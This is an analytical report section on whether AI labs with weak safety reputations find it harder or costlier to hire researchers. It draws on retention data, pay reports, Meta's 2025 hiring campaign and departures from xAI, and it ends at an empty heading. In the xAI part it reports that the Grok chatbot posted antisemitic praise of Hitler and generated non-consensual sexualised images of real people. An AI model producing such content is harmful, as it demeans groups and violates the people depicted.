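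SignalFire's wording describes the likelihood of a move, but the firm seems to have compared raw numbers of moves. It says some of the imbalance is to be expected because DeepMind has a larger, longer-serving team. That difference would matter much less if SignalFire had already divided by headcount. It published neither the headcounts nor the number of moves, so readers cannot check. The Decoder's *Google keeps losing top AI researchers to rivals* cites the figure as background to the departures of June 2026, saying that DeepMind engineers switch to Anthropic eleven times more often than the other way round. It gives no date for the figure, which was then more than a year old.

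If SignalFire did count moves, Zeki's data can be used to estimate roughly what ratios growth alone would produce. Adding leavers to growth gives yearly hiring of about 159% of headcount at Anthropic and 118% at OpenAI. If recruitment were random, only about 1.35 people would then move from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who moved the other way. The expected ratio for DeepMind and Anthropic is between about 3 to 1 and 5 to 1, depending on which of Zeki's quarterly ratios is used to estimate DeepMind's hiring rate. New recruits seldom leave in their first year, when many have no vested shares, and Anthropic had proportionally more of them than DeepMind did. Allowing for that would raise the DeepMind estimate further.

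On these numbers, growth could explain perhaps half or more of the DeepMind figure, but little of the OpenAI one. Engineers seem to have preferred Anthropic to OpenAI around 2024. OpenAI's superalignment team broke up and Jan Leike moved to Anthropic in that period, so OpenAI's treatment of safety is a reasonable explanation. Another is that Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and could recruit former colleagues.

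### Accepted offers and a recruiter's ranking

Refused offers would be the most direct evidence of a hiring penalty. The figure people cite is a 95% offer acceptance rate at Anthropic, which SignalFire gave in the summary of a January 2026 post on what start-ups can learn from the company. The summary doesn't explain how the number was calculated. SignalFire's database could not be the source, because career profiles don't list the jobs people turned down. Only Anthropic knows how many offers it made, so the figure presumably came from the company or someone close to it.

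A high acceptance rate is also fairly easy to achieve, because recruiters commonly find out whether a candidate is likely to accept before making a formal offer. Suppose a lab wants to hire 400 people, and 200 tell its recruiters they are not interested. If it makes offers to the other 200 and 190 accept, it can report a 95% acceptance rate despite hiring fewer than half of the people it wanted. A careless lab that researchers avoided could report the same rate, because those researchers would never reach the offer stage.

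In August 2026 Jc Christian, president of the recruitment firm Christian & Timbers, ranked xAI, which got an F on the AI Safety Index, third among the companies whose staff are hardest to poach. He placed Anthropic first, OpenAI second, the software company Palantir fourth and Google DeepMind fifth. The Thai news site RYT9 reports that he presented the list at an investor meeting held by Truist Securities, an American stockbroker.

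The list grew out of a study of a different kind of employee, "forward-deployed engineers", who install AI systems at customers' companies and adapt them to the business. Over six months, Christian's firm, Christian & Timbers, interviewed more than 250 senior executives and analysed more than 300 forward-deployed engineers and other AI professionals. It estimates that fewer than 2,000 forward-deployed engineers are first-rate and that about 80% of those work or have worked at Palantir. Truist then used the study to support its advice to buy Palantir's shares, according to 商傳媒's *AI人才戰激烈 專家：Anthropic成美國最難挖角科技公司* (2026), a Taiwanese report. Neither account includes Christian's method for scoring the companies.

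xAI's third place is therefore weak evidence about researchers. Staff can also be hard to poach for reasons that have nothing to do with liking their employer. They may hold large unvested share grants, or their employer may match any outside offer, which would count as a cost of a bad reputation if reputation was why it had to.

| Lab | Safety grade, July 2026 | Two-year retention (SignalFire, May 2025) | Engineers hired per engineer lost (SignalFire, August 2025) | Researchers and engineers hired per one lost (Zeki) | Place on Christian's list |
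|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) | 1 |
| OpenAI | C | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 5 |
| Meta | D+ | 64% (whole company) | 2.07 (whole company) | 3 (2025) | outside the top five |
| xAI | F | no figure | no figure | no figure | 3 |

Anthropic ranks first in every column. The order of the other labs does not follow their safety grades, even allowing for the grades being more recent than most of the hiring figures. Google DeepMind kept more of its early recruits than OpenAI did but has since had much worse hiring ratios. Meta, with a lower grade than DeepMind, was expanding faster. xAI, the only lab here with a failing grade, appears only on the list that comes with the least explanation.

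### Google DeepMind's losses in 2026

According to Fortune (2026), DeepMind used to boast that nobody ever left. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on the company's Gemini models, announced he was leaving for OpenAI. He co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google had paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of his start-up's team, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, said he was leaving for Anthropic. His AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel followed him there. In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, left with three other senior figures to found the start-up Discovery Loop.

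DeepMind's grade on the AI Safety Index stayed at C between the winter and summer editions, so its staff losses are a useful test of how much departures reflect a lab's safety reputation.

Three current and two former employees told Nolan that the departures were due to cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration about Google's position in the AI race, falling morale, and the appeal of getting shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they go public. Safety is not among the reasons Nolan lists. Staff who are unhappy that their lab is behind want it to move faster, and if many researchers feel this way, competition for talent puts pressure on labs to speed up.

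Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, connects the losses to DeepMind's restrictions on publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a tougher review of research papers and a six-month embargo on some about generative AI. This fits Scott Stern's finding that biologists would accept less money for a job that let them take part in open science. DeepMind had offered unusual scientific freedom, and when it reduced that freedom, it needed to offer more of something else. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab were "suddenly" building products for Google.

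Zeki also found that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. Meta's high share suggests that safety did not decide where these people went. But Meta hires in large numbers, and without a count of everyone each company hired, we can't tell whether DeepMind's leavers favoured it or avoided it. Nolan gives no figure for xAI, where a hiring penalty should be easiest to see.

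In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires among the companies Zeki follows fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Anthropic and the French lab Mistral, which are at opposite ends of the AI Safety Index, gained the most. Mistral can offer engineers a leading job in Paris and shares in a young company, and that seems to have been enough to attract them despite its low safety rating.

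Some of the figures make DeepMind's position look worse than it is. Zeki says DeepMind gained about 12 people for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in April 2023. If Zeki counted Brain's staff as arrivals when they changed the employer on their profiles, the starting figure is too high. The final quarter was also incomplete, because Zeki collected its data in August.

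DeepMind gained specialists in language models and systems that handle images and sound, although Nolan reports a net loss. These specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners, but DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left. For every 100 leavers, it therefore lost about 19 such specialists and gained about 31. Their lower share among recruits may still matter to Google.

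The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, the version that made the system's reputation, has 29 named authors, of whom 13 have since left. The 16 who remain after five years are 55% of the group, slightly more than the 52% of engineers at established technology companies who stay for four years, though a headcount understates the loss of a Nobel laureate.

Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, responded to the June departures by saying that Google had the deepest research bench of any lab. The Decoder cited the coming stock-market listings as one likely reason for the departures. Alphabet's shares already trade publicly, so a new stock grant at DeepMind is unlikely to double in value in five months, as one at Anthropic did. Even a researcher who cared nothing about safety would have had good reason to leave DeepMind for Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026.

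### Who pays the most

If researchers dislike working for careless labs, those labs should have to pay more for the same work. But Anthropic has a reputation for taking safety seriously, and in the summer of 2026 the engineer Gergely Orosz remarked that it reportedly pays more than any other AI lab, including OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* makes the same claim in its headline but gives no pay figures to support it.

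The public records that might test the claim are all incomplete. An American company that wants to employ a foreign worker on an H-1B visa must tell the Department of Labor what wage it will pay, and the department publishes the filings. They are official and let anyone compare labs by job title, but they cover only sponsored workers and exclude shares. Two labs could each declare a salary of $400,000 while one added $300,000 a year in shares and the other $3 million. Labs compete for senior people mainly with shares, so a lab with a weak safety reputation could be paying much more to hire them without the difference appearing in the filings.

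Company accounts do include share-based pay, so dividing its yearly cost by the number of employees gives an average. Anthropic's prospectus should make this possible for a formerly private lab, because American rules require audited accounts. However, the average covers sales and office staff as well as researchers, and for Google and Meta it covers the whole company. Accounts also normally value a grant at the share price on the day the company made it. A grant of $4 million over four years therefore appears as a cost of $1 million a year, even if the share price then triples and the employee receives $3 million a year.

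Pay-sharing sites such as Levels.fyi collect data on both salary and shares from people who choose to report them. The data is more useful for studying the pay of ordinary engineers than that of the few hundred researchers labs compete for, who rarely have a reason to publish their terms.

Even with perfect records, whether labs with weak safety reputations appear to pay a premium would depend on how one values private shares. Suppose a private lab with a good safety reputation offers a researcher $500,000 a year in salary and $1.5 million a year in shares at the latest valuation. A listed company with a poor reputation offers the same person $1.8 million a year in cash and shares that can be sold at once. At face value, the private lab pays $200,000 more. If the researcher marks its shares down by 30% because they are hard to sell and might fall, its offer is worth $1.55 million, and the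 listed company pays $250,000 more. If the researcher expects the private lab's shares to double, its offer is worth $3.5 million.

Nolan's sources roughly describe Meta and Microsoft as offering cash, and OpenAI and Anthropic as offering shares that might rise sharply. Meta may therefore be making large cash offers to compensate people for its safety reputation, its weaker position in AI, or shares with less room to rise.

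Anthropic reportedly pays the most, but that may be because it hires abler people, so labs with weaker safety reputations could still have to pay more to hire the same person. Stern avoided this problem by comparing offers made to the same person. The reports do count against a strong version of the talent-discipline argument, in which researchers accept lower pay to work at a careful lab. If Orosz is right, Anthropic pays top rates despite its reputation.

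### Recruits who come for the money

Orosz was responding to an Axios story, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. In it, a single unnamed source says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has expressed concern about new recruits joining for the money rather than the mission. The article includes no statement from Amodei. People online mocked the complaint because Anthropic was reportedly paying the most.

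The worry makes sense in the marginal-hire model. In the invented pool of 1,000 researchers, 200 are safety-minded and would each give up $1 million a year to avoid a careless lab. A careful lab that needs 150 people can fill every post from those 200 and could pay them less than careless labs do. When it grows to 300, at least 100 of its staff must come from the other 800, who will take the best offer from any lab. If the lab pays everyone the same, it must now pay all 300 the market rate. The safety-minded staff still prefer to work there, but their preference no longer saves the lab money.

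Zeki estimates that Anthropic's headcount more than doubled each year. Growing that fast, it may well have run out of people who would join for the mission alone. That would explain why it paid the highest salaries in the industry even though it was the favourite of safety-minded researchers. It would also mean that a good reputation helps a lab most while it is small.

People who don't think much about safety could have many of the motives that Axios lists for moving between labs. Besides money, top researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds, and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. Some want to secure their fortunes before AI systems can do more of their work and weaken their bargaining position. An executive recruiter mentioned "some ego about changing the world". The listed motive closest to safety is "ideological differences".

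Anthropic appears to be trying to screen for motive. The Next Web cites reports that its culture interviews probe whether candidates are worried enough about AI, a practice critics compare to a cult's. The interviews could raise the company's acceptance rate and retention by removing candidates who might have turned down an offer or left early. They could do little to screen out candidates who have learned what to say, and with pay packages worth millions, many will have learned.

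Retention after Anthropic's stock trades publicly will be a better test of whether staff stay for the mission, because those who came for the money can then sell their vested shares and leave. The people who joined during the rapid expansion of 2025 will reach their second anniversary in 2027. Calculating their retention rate by SignalFire's method would show whether its 80% figure applies to the company as a whole or only to its first few hundred employees.

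## Meta's 2025 hiring campaign

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire about 50 of the world's best AI researchers within a few months. It had disappointing models, a weak safety record and more than $60 billion in yearly profit. If researchers avoid careless labs, many should have turned Meta down or demanded much higher pay to join.

### From Llama 4 to a new lab

The campaign grew out of the failure of Llama 4, the family of language models that Meta released in April 2025. The models fell short of expectations, and critics accused Meta of publishing misleading test scores for them, according to Fortune (2025). Unlike its main rivals, Meta also had no reasoning model, a type that works through a problem step by step before answering.

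Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then began recruiting people himself. He contacted employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs by email and WhatsApp, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. He had spent months compiling a wish list, known in Silicon Valley as "The List". The people on it typically had doctorates from universities such as Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon and experience at OpenAI or DeepMind, according to iTiger's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach*, a repost of another Journal article. Zuckerberg visited some candidates at home, occasionally bringing homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

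In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's chief AI officer. Zuckerberg had also tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The company refused, but its co-founder Daniel Gross joined Meta.

On 30 June Zuckerberg told staff that Meta's work on large models would move into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. His memo named 11 recruits: seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the voice start-up Sesame. The OpenAI group included Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4. Meta soon made him the division's chief scientist (Wagner 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). In the memo, Zuckerberg advertised Meta's computing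 power, its experience with products that reach billions of people and its freedom to act boldly, but did not mention safety.

### What Meta offered

Almost every pay figure in circulation came from a rival or an unnamed source. The most famous came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said on a podcast in June that Meta was offering many of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and more than that in yearly pay, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Later that month, the three researchers who led OpenAI's Zurich office announced that they were joining Meta. One of them, Lucas Beyer, called the $100 million "fake news", according to *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (Gerut, 2025). When someone suggested that Altman had used the figure to make real offers look stingy, Beyer agreed and called it "a brilliant move".

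Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was "just being dishonest". According to his account in The Verge's *Meta says it’s winning the talent war with OpenAI*, the largest sums were for a very small number of senior leaders and were not signing bonuses. Bosworth had his own reason to play the offers down, since the employees might wonder why nobody had offered them as much.

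Journalists have reported figures for a few individual deals. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) relays a figure for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025) gives one for an engineer who led Apple's AI models team, whom other reports name as Ruoming Pang. The Next Web (2026) gives the highest figure, for Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab who refused Meta in the summer and joined in October. Field's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* (2025) is the best source on more ordinary AI jobs.

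| Reported pay | For whom | Standing of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million signing bonuses | "A lot of people" at OpenAI | Altman's claim, which Bosworth and Beyer rejected |
| Up to $300 million over four years | Some top recruits | Press reports, which Meta disputes |
| $1.5 billion over six years | Tulloch | Press reports |
| $250 million over four years | Deitke | New York Times report |
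| $200 million over several years | Pang | Bloomberg report |
| $1 million to $1.4 million a year | Many AI roles | The Verge's reporting |

Zuckerberg has confirmed only that Meta pays extra. In July he said that "a lot of the numbers specifically have been inaccurate", but that there was "an absolute premium for the best and most talented people". Even Meta's ordinary AI offers were high by the company's standards. According to its filings, the median employee earned $417,400 in 2024, so a role at $1 million to $1.4 million paid roughly 2.4 to 3.4 times as much.

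*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that recruits received a signing bonus, a salary and shares, which Meta typically tied to performance and sometimes spread over more than four years. Meta also compensated people for shares they gave up by leaving their old employer, and this part of the pay had nothing to do with how researchers felt about Meta. According to Field, the price of an OpenAI share unit rose from $67 in May 2023 to $210 at the end of 2024. If OpenAI had granted someone $3 million of units at the lower price, vesting over four years, the grant would be worth $9.4 million at the higher one. Someone who left halfway through would lose about $4.7 million, which any rival would have to make up, however careful it was about safety.

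### Where the recruits came from

There are three counts of the recruits, made on different dates and by different methods. The middle one is a spreadsheet of 44 staff that the investor Deedy Das posted in July. Neowin's *Meta's Superintelligence team staffed by 50% Chinese talent, 40% ex-OpenAI* (2025) describes it. The spreadsheet supposedly came from an anonymous Meta employee, and nobody has verified it.

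| Former employer | Zuckerberg's memo, 30 June (11 people) | Leaked list, July (44 people) | Wall Street Journal, mid-August (more than 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 | about 18 | more than 20 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 2 | about 9 | at least 13 |
| Anthropic | 1 | no figure | 2 |
| xAI | 0 | no figure | 3 |
| Apple | 0 | no figure | 3 |
| Scale AI | 0, besides Wang | about 7 | no figure |

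These figures count only acceptances, and the acceptance rate can't be calculated because nobody outside Meta knows how many offers it made. The totals do show that Meta filled its posts.

In July, Field reported that Anthropic and DeepMind had lost far fewer people to Meta than OpenAI had. But by late August, Business Insider's *Meta raids Google DeepMind and Scale AI for its all-star superintelligence team* (2025) had found on LinkedIn at least ten more people Meta had hired from DeepMind.

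Anthropic's low figure is harder to interpret because Anthropic was smaller than OpenAI. If it employed a third as many of the people Meta wanted, and Meta drew from the two labs at the same rate, five or six of their 22 recruits would be expected to come from Anthropic, with about a 6% chance of two or fewer. If Anthropic had only a fifth as many such people, that chance rises to about 27%. Researchers also move in groups, which makes a lopsided result more likely. The Zurich researchers left OpenAI together, and Meta signed four of their colleagues on a single Friday, as Fortune reported. Anthropic probably did lose a smaller share of its researchers than OpenAI, but 22 people are too few to show how much smaller. Joel Pobar, the one Anthropic recruit in Zuckerberg's memo, had previously worked at Meta for 11 years.

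Safety could explain some of that gap. A person familiar with Anthropic told Field that its focus on safety was a convincing pitch to recruits and a key reason for its low turnover. But Anthropic's staff also had shares that were about to become far more valuable, and OpenAI had troubles. Its board had fired and rehired Altman in 2023, its staff had discovered contract terms that seemed to threaten their shares, and it was trying to change from a nonprofit into a for-profit company. One of Field's sources said this turbulence had left mission-driven people "less anchored to the institution" and therefore easier to poach.

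If that explanation is right, it is a problem for the talent-discipline argument, because some researchers who had lost faith in OpenAI's mission took jobs at a lab that the AI Safety Index graded lower than OpenAI. The damage to OpenAI's reputation would have made them more open to offers from any lab, including whichever one offered the most money.

### What candidates held against Meta

There is little evidence of how researchers saw Meta's approach to safety in mid-2025. The AI Safety Index gave the company a D that winter. The closest evidence from the time of the campaign concerns Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), Meta's long-standing research group, whose head, Joelle Pineau, left that spring. Some people thought FAIR's restructuring showed that Meta was putting products ahead of research. Field writes that some safety experts worry about this across the industry.

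Candidates and former staff mostly complained about things other than safety. *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem* (Goldman, 2025) reported their objections in June, before the new division existed. One researcher said that people no longer trusted Meta after it laid off about 3,600 employees, roughly 5% of its workforce, earlier that year. Erik Meijer, a former senior director of engineering, said that Meta lacked leaders who were good at turning research into products, and that money would not keep people if their peers saw the company as "a black mark on your resume". Most of the researchers behind the original Llama model had already left.

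Field heard similar doubts. An engineer who ignored Meta's recruiters had heard that staff worked around the clock, and he suspected that managers could use subjective performance targets to withhold pay. Friends had also told him that Meta expected people to compromise on their values about AI, the closest any of these accounts comes to a complaint about safety. Others doubted Wang, who had no research background and whose company did not build frontier models. Meta's best entry ranked 30th on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

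Some insiders did tell Field that researchers want an employer that shares their values. Those values included concern for safety and the social effects of AI, but also a wish to advance the technology faster than anyone else.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked safety to Meta's weak models in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He said that people who take the consequences of powerful AI seriously want to work at the frontier so that they can steer the technology safely, and that Meta was not there. He was talking about a competitor that was hiring his staff. But if he is right, a safety-minded researcher could turn Meta down because it was behind, which is the same reason an ambitious researcher who wanted to work on the best models would give.

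Few people complained about safety, but Meta approached few of those most likely to. In his memo, Zuckerberg praised the 11 recruits for training models, building voice and image systems and making software run efficiently, and did not describe any of them as a safety researcher. Business Insider reported that at least six people joined Meta's safety and evaluations team from Scale AI, in which Meta had just bought a stake. Meta may have hired them for convenience, or because specialists elsewhere were hard to attract. Some offers expired within hours, and offers could also come with limits on discussing them, according to an OpenAI blog post that Field quotes. Candidates with such offers had little time to look into Meta's safety practices and perhaps no permission to talk about them afterwards.

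### What the premium was for

Meta's premium could reflect a hiring penalty for its safety reputation, its weak position in AI, or urgency. A company in a hurry pays people extra to decide within days, when many of them would have come for less after a few months of persuasion. All three explanations predict enormous offers in the summer of 2025, but they differ in what they predict elsewhere.

| Evidence | If researchers mind Meta's safety record | If they mind that it is behind | If Meta is in a hurry |
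|---|---|---|---|
| Competing offers at equal pay | They choose a more careful lab, even a weaker one | They choose a leading lab, even a careless one | Meta wins its fair share |
| Offers to alignment researchers and to equally scarce engineers | Alignment researchers cost more | Little difference | Little difference |
| Pay after Meta's models catch up | Stays high | Falls | Falls |

Nobody has published the competing offers, but the timing of the campaign gives a little evidence of why Meta's pay jumped. Meijer told Goldman that AI companies watched one another's pay closely, so that on average it was very similar. The nine-figure packages followed the failure of Llama 4, and Meta's treatment of AI risk did not change suddenly that spring. Meta had fallen behind and was in a hurry, which explains the jump better than its safety reputation does, although that reputation could account for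 a smaller, older difference in pay that the jump hides.

The size of the market also suggests that Meta did not need to pay a safety premium. Industry insiders told Goldman that fewer than 1,000 people in the world could build the most advanced language models, and Meta wanted about 50. In the marginal-hire model, a lab that needs 50 people from a pool of 1,000 pays no safety premium unless more than 950 of them are safety-minded. But Zuckerberg was recruiting specific people, so Meta could still have paid heavily for the few who cared about safety.

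Meta could also easily afford the pay it offered. If the 50 recruits cost an average of $20 million a year each, which is probably a high guess because only a few deals reached nine figures, the total would be $1 billion a year. That is about 1.5% of the $64 billion to $72 billion that Meta planned to spend on data centres and other capital in 2025. With that much being spent, a researcher who shortens a delay by a few weeks may be worth almost any salary. If part of the premium did compensate recruits for Meta's safety record, paying it was easier for the company than slowing down its products, so the cost gave it little reason to reform.

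### The recruits a year later

The first departures came within weeks. In August 2025 Meta froze most hiring in the division and reorganised it into four teams. TBD Lab, which included many of the star recruits, would train the largest models. The other three teams were FAIR, a products group and an infrastructure group.

*The AI Researchers That Mark Zuckerberg Lured to Work for Him* (Christian) cites a Wired report that Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, both recruited from OpenAI, were returning there. Rishabh Agarwal also left, praising the talent and computing power of Meta's new lab and saying that he wanted "a different kind of risk". A Meta spokesman said that Knight had worked in TBD Lab but that Verma and Agarwal had never started there, according to *What's really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (Field, 2025). None of the three publicly blamed Meta's approach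 to safety.

Longer-serving staff had more reason to leave. Meta dissolved the team behind Llama, and at least three of its members announced that they were leaving around 15 August, when a batch of their shares vested. The company later cut 600 jobs at FAIR, and Yann LeCun, its best-known scientist, left after 12 years. Pay deals for newcomers may have given existing staff another reason to leave. Amy Anton, a recruiter at the investment firm Lightspeed, warned in July that public contests for expensive stars leave existing employees feeling undervalued.

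Meta kept recruiting anyway, and by April 2026 it had hired five founding members of Thinking Machines Lab. Business Insider later counted seven. Thinking Machines had in turn hired more people from Meta than from any other employer, according to 4o4 AI's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. One was Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of PyTorch, the software that most AI research runs on. In August 2026 the researcher Luke Metz left OpenAI for Meta (Fried 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*), only a few months after returning to OpenAI from Thinking Machines. That month Axios noted that several of Meta's most prized recruits had quickly left, some for OpenAI.

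Meta also hired academics. The security researcher Dawn Song joined in June 2026, and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois followed in July. University researchers who move to the labs mainly want computing power that universities cannot afford, according to 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which summarises reporting by The Information. All three work on making AI systems secure or trustworthy, so one might have expected them to be choosier than most about a lab's safety record. The three had also co-founded Virtue AI, a start-up that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Meta ended its arrangement with the company in October, and a spokesperson said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned", according to Gold (2026) in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*.

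Tulloch, the most expensive recruit, left Meta in less than a year. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he delayed his departure until Meta had launched its Muse family of models and its AI assistant. Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company* (2026) describes his reasons as unclear. If his reported $1.5 billion had vested evenly over six years, he would have earned about $230 million of it in 11 months. The real terms are private, but this estimate shows why a headline figure is a poor guide to what a lab ends up paying.

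The Muse models are the best evidence of whether the team Meta hired could do the job. The first, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a little over nine months after the memo in which Zuckerberg promised to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". The Chinese site that published 张's article claimed in a July headline that Meta's first paid model beat Google's and cost a quarter as much as Anthropic's. A headline is not an independent test, and a company may set a low price to attract customers to a weaker product. Still, the models show that the new team could produce and sell a successor to Llama despite the departures. It is unclear from the models how much the recruits contributed, because Meta was also buying far more computing power.

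Meta's 2025 hiring campaign is strong evidence that a lab with a weak safety reputation can assemble a capable team. Meta hired people who had built OpenAI's and Google's leading models, without promising them anything about safety. The campaign is much weaker evidence about whether Meta's reputation made hiring more expensive. With Anthropic's reputation and the same failing models, Meta might have paid just as much, or it might have hired the same people for half the money. Nothing that Meta or its recruits have made public is enough to tell which.

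## xAI's recruiting through the Grok controversies

Meta's safety reputation was weak both before and after its hiring campaign, so nobody can compare its recruiting with and without a weak reputation. Elon Musk's lab, xAI, comes closer to allowing that comparison. Musk started it in 2023, saying it would be a safer alternative to OpenAI, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Its chatbot, Grok, then caused two public scandals about six months apart. If researchers avoid careless labs, xAI should have found it harder to hire and keep staff after each scandal.

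### The two scandals

In July 2025 Grok began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic messages on X, the social network that xAI had bought that March. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had to change the chatbot to stop it. Within days xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without publishing a report on its safety tests, and AI researchers objected publicly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless. Both worked for competitors, but they also belonged to the small community from which xAI recruits.

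Around the turn of 2026, X users used Grok to produce sexualised images of real people without their consent, and some of the images allegedly showed children. After a delay, xAI said it had blocked such images. In February Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a large inquiry into Grok's use of personal data. By June regulators and police in several countries were investigating the images, and xAI faced lawsuits over them. These details come from *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for prospective shareholders in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had bought xAI on 2 February.

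### What the dates add

A plain comparison of xAI with Anthropic mixes safety reputation with everything else that separates them, including their founders, their money and the quality of their models. Comparing xAI just before a scandal with xAI just after it removes most of those differences. It does not remove changes that affected every lab, such as Meta's hiring campaign in the summer of 2025. Economists deal with these by subtracting the change at similar employers that had no scandal:

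effect = (xAI after − xAI before) − (other labs after − other labs before).

In an invented example, 8% of xAI's researchers left in the half-year before a scandal and 15% in the half-year after it, while the departure rate at other labs rose from 6% to 9%. xAI's rate rose by seven points and the others' by three, so the estimated effect of the scandal is four points.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate a scandal's effect from that of anything else that happened to xAI at the same time. Grok 4 did very well on benchmarks, so in July 2025 the lab became more attractive to ambitious researchers just as it became less attractive to safety-minded ones. The merger with SpaceX came only weeks after the second scandal. People also take time to leave, especially if some of their shares are about to vest, so the date someone leaves may not show whether they decided to go before or after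 a scandal.

A scandal can also damage a lab's reputation without making it harder to hire. In the hypothetical pool of 1,000 researchers, a scandal could turn 100 of the 800 indifferent ones against xAI and still leave 700 to fill 300 posts at ordinary pay. Researchers who already distrusted Musk may never have applied, in which case a scandal could not drive them away.

### After the antisemitic posts

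Few people left xAI after the first scandal. Igor Babuschkin, one of the 11 people who founded the company with Musk, left in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm. Two other co-founders had left over roughly the previous two years. If one founder leaves a year on average, the chance that at least one will leave in any half-year is about 40%, so Babuschkin's departure is not evidence that the scandal drove people out.

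Meta's recruiting, with its very high pay, gave unhappy xAI staff an obvious alternative, but only three of the more than 50 people Meta had hired by mid-August came from xAI. xAI was smaller than OpenAI, but if many of its staff had left after Grok's Hitler posts, more than three would probably have gone to Meta.

That August, Musk claimed that strong engineers were moving from Meta to xAI without extreme pay, and that xAI's shares had more room to grow. If he was right, xAI was not paying extra to make up for its reputation a month after the scandal. But he gave no figures, and he was trying to recruit.

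### After the sexualised images

Far more people left after the second scandal. By 11 February 2026, Nolan had counted two founders and at least six other researchers who had announced in the previous few weeks that they were leaving. By the end of March, Musk was the only founder left. The table combines Nolan's account with Mint's *Elon Musk's xAI has lost all 8 of its original co-founders*, which relays Business Insider's reporting.

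| Founder | Role at xAI | Left | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Former Google engineer | February 2025 | Nolan gives none |
| Igor Babuschkin | Co-founder | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | Co-founder | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu | Led the reasoning team | 9 February 2026 | Stated no grievance |
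| Jimmy Ba | Led research and safety | 10 February 2026 | Thanked Musk and stated no grievance |
| Toby Pohlen, Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang | Co-founders | Between mid-February and late March 2026 | Left during the restructuring |
| Manuel Kroiss | Led pretraining, the main stage of training a model | Late March 2026 | Left during the restructuring |
| Ross Nordeen | Musk's operational deputy | 27 March 2026 | Left during the restructuring |

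Two founders left in roughly the company's first two years, one in the second half of 2025, and the remaining eight in the first three months of 2026. Chance does not explain this jump, but the merger might. Yang was the only founder to leave between the scandal and the merger, and he cited his health. The other seven left within eight weeks of the merger. Some of them may have decided to resign in January, while the scandal was at its height, and kept working for a few weeks.

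The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk’s xAI founding team fully exits* (2026) attributes the recent departures mainly to restructuring. The merger made xAI part of a larger group of Musk's companies, which changed reporting lines and reduced the independence that start-up founders expect. Musk reorganised the lab in February, and several of the people he then put in charge of important projects also left. He said in March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it.

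Some of the people who left xAI did not choose to. Musk wrote that the company "had to part with some people" to work faster. xAI also cut dozens of jobs, including in the teams behind Grok Imagine, which generates images and video, and Macrohard, an AI agent project. These dismissals are not evidence that researchers avoid careless labs, so the total number of departures overstates how many people rejected xAI. Nobody has published a list that separates the people Musk pushed out from those who resigned.

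### The reasons leavers gave

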